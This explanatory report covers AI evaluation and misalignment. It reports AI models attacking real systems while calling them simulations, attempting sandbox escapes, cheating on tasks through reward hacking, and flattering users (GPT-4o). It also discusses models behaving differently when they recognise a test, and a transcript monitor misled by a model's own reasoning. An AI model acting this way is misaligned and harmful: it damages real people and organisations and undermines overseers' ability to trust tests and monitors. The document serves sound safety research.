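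Their forecaster uses a language model to read the dataset and rate how consistently it encourages the failure in question and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often that failure appeared in earlier experiments and how often the target model already fails. Chen and colleagues fitted the forecaster to the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets left out of the fitting.

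The forecaster's AUC was 0.801, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly for a forecast. The forecaster's probabilities were less impressive, with an average squared error of 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for giving every combination the overall rate of 22%.

A model's failure rate before fine-tuning, used alone, predicted failure afterward with an AUC of only 0.41, slightly worse than guessing. Reading the training data carefully helped more than knowing how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data. For this kind of failure, developers should therefore spend more effort examining new training data than retesting the current model.

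Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove risky examples from a real dataset, the fine-tuned models usually chose fewer misaligned answers, but longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 showed no clear benefit. They tested only fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, far fewer than a developer would use to produce a new model. The forecaster could also miss a failure that needs a trigger, because it learns from questions that may not contain that trigger.

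## Language-model tests that differed from real use

Tests can miss a failure because they don't include its trigger. For example, some models gave misaligned answers mainly when a question asked for Python or mentioned fishing. The trigger can also be something that differs between tests in general and real use.

OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch:

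- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- In a trial with a small number of users, OpenAI looked at ratings, preferences and usage patterns. The users seemed to like the new version.
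- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some worried about its tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off, but their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

OpenAI finished launching a new version of GPT‑4o on April 25. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By April 27, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

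The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in it.

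Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers, and OpenAI agrees that it should have paid the testers more attention. But a vague sense that something is wrong does not tell developers what to fix, and OpenAI does not report how often testers have felt the same about harmless updates. The lack of a sycophancy test seems more serious, since the company had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI said it would add such tests and block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an early trial phase for volunteers.

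### Evaluation awareness

A sycophancy test would probably have caught the GPT-4o problem, because nothing suggests that the model behaved differently when OpenAI tested it. Evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to assume, that it is being tested, is harder to deal with.

Testers can measure how well a model recognizes tests by asking it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Testers can also count how often a model says, without being asked, that it might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor, according to the system card that Anthropic published in 2025. The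 two measures aren't comparable, because a model may not mention a test that it could easily identify.

Neither measurement shows whether awareness of being tested changes what a model does. To find out, testers can keep the task the same, edit the signs that it is a test, and see whether the model acts differently. They can also look in the model's internal activity for evidence that it suspects a test.

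A clean test record is much weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but recognises 900 of them. Only the other 100 are evidence about real use, and by the rule of three they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 were informative. The testers usually don't know which 100 those are. If the model recognises every test, the results put no upper limit on its failure rate in real use.

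Ordinary overfitting can also produce good tests and bad behaviour in use. A model that has seen many test-like examples in training may have learned the right responses to those examples without distinguishing tests from anything else. The model that became safe in chats but stayed misaligned as an agent, for instance, need not have recognised the chats as tests. In principle, two experiments can separate the explanations:

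| What testers change | Overfitted model | Evaluation-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| New task, still obviously a test | Behaves worse | Still behaves well |
| Familiar task, with the signs of a test removed | Still behaves well | Behaves worse |

Writing new questions exposed inflated scores in school mathematics, but it does not solve evaluation awareness if the new questions still look like a test. A model can have both problems, and removing every sign of a test is difficult.

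### Cybersecurity tests on the real internet

In 2026, some models made the opposite mistake and described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such cases, in which models entered real systems, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's tests had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

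*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines incidents that covered seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | How it described its surroundings | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real | Uploaded malicious software to a public repository and entered a security company's database |
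| Internal research model | A replica of the entire internet | Entered outside systems, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that it assumed was part of the exercise | Attacked the company in four runs |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet analysed in depth | Entered outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed the Opus 4.6 incident because it overlooked some transcripts in which the model had internet access. It came across those transcripts in August, while assembling material for outside investigators, and found the incident when it scanned them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them in a second stage. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

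Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. The company reran the model from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. In several places, it had dismissed signs that its surroundings were real by noting that its next step would work either way. Separate copies that each saw one piece of evidence, without the preceding work, were much more likely to interpret it as a sign of a real system. This is good evidence that pursuing the task distorted the model's reading of its situation. Analysis of its internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state.

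The internal research model stopped after recognising that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from that moment, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the reruns. One good outcome can therefore be weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to a simulation. It now attributes them to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, which favours evidence that justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also concedes that it should not have inferred what Claude believed solely from what Claude said. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration was the best explanation, then later walked the letter back.

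Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue goals beyond the exercises. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for the attacks, but biased reasoning could cause other harm on other tasks.

Similar failures occurred in a separate test without a misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a similar exercise, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11 to 35%. Agents based on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions online in UK testing, as Stokel-Walker reports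 in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

Testers usually worry that evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. In these incidents, models behaved worse when they said they were in a simulation, although the situations were real. A model that does harm only when it thinks nothing is real can still do real harm if it wrongly convinces itself of that.

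### Automated auditing

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted behaviour this severe. They included automated auditing, in which one model invents scenarios to find misbehaviour in another, known as the target. Anthropic has released a simpler version of its auditing tool under the name Petri. An audit works roughly as follows:

1. People describe a situation or a kind of behaviour to investigate.
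2. The auditor model fills in the details, writes the other side of the conversation and simulates the tools and systems that the target uses.
3. It responds to what the target does and tries different approaches to draw out misbehaviour.
4. Another model scores the transcripts, and people can read those with the worst scores.

Bloom, a related Anthropic tool, generates many scenarios to measure how often a single chosen behaviour appears. Both tools make it easy to vary a situation, but somebody still has to think of what to look for. Anthropic says it had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. An auditor that only varied more ordinary exercises could easily have missed this combination.

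Once Anthropic knew the conditions, its auditor reproduced the behaviour easily. In one scenario, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise was outside the permitted systems. In another, the target had to cross the boundary of its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, to finish an ordinary technical task. Everything outside the boundary was simulated.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, capture-the-flag | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
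|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across these scenarios, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. Opus 4.7 had one of the lower rates in the first scenario, although it had attacked a real company in four runs. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact ranking, which depends on details of the auditor.

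Whenever a model did something severely harmful in the first scenario, it had described at least part of the situation as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but described the people or accounts it met as bots or actors. The environment was in fact simulated, and some of the simulated people's messages may have read like a language model's writing. The test therefore cannot establish what the model would do to a target it considered real.

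The same uncertainty applies to the improvement in newer models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 decided less often that the scenario was fake, and they were also less likely to cause severe harm when they did think so. Anthropic suspects that better training environments helped. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the evaluation explains the newer models' better behaviour in their investigation of the UK incident. Improvements from better training should carry over to real use, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may not.

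These percentages don't measure how often models fail in real use. Uesato and colleagues could correct the results of their guided search because they knew how often each starting condition normally occurred. Nobody knows how often users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits, so the auditor's results can't be corrected in the same way. The auditor also tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably makes such behaviour more common than it would be in a fixed version of the same scenario.

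Audits can still help narrow down causes. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of this incident, and none of the eight Claude models in the table attacked the simulated company. Anthropic had also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. That version attacked the company in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that learning to cheat in training can lead to more serious misbehaviour.

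An audit of biased reasoning was less helpful in explaining the differences. Across twelve scenarios designed to provoke such reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, where 10 is the worst score. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored slightly worse, at about 4.5 to 4.7, yet both caused severe harm much less often than Mythos 5 in the capture-the-flag scenario. Evidently, biased reasoning alone does not determine whether a model acts on it.

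### Comparing developers' models

Tests by an outside group avoid some of the problems of a company auditing its own models. The security company Gray Swan publishes such results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, described by Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

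| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences are convincing, but some of the small ones could be due to chance. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5, for example, is probably 1.2 to 7.8%, given the range Faisal reports. Models from the same developer also differ widely, so knowing who developed a model doesn't replace testing the version a customer will use.

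A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Customers can therefore learn more from the results for each environment than from the ranking.

Models also rank differently depending on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which reduces contamination but does not stop a model from recognising an unfamiliar scenario as a test. The company funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

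### Assurances and outside review

Developers use evidence of this kind to argue that their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

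METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

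The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions during the publication process. Their agreement therefore gives the rating useful outside support, though they did not independently investigate the models.

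Anthropic's experiments support the doubts about detection. One of its monitors is a language model that reads transcripts after the event, looking for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. When run on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would not work in every case, since the monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

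Other safeguards did better. The filters on Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three of the incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic has since built monitors to block dangerous actions as they happen, which caught these behaviours reliably. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it built the monitors.

The argument from limited capabilities also depends on capability tests, which would underestimate a model that deliberately did badly in them. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger hidden capabilities among its report's limitations. Even if today's measurements are accurate, the argument will weaken as models improve. In September, before the review came out, Anthropic announced a separate agreement for METR to investigate the four cybersecurity incidents with much wider access, including to other transcripts and to employees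 who may share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend it.
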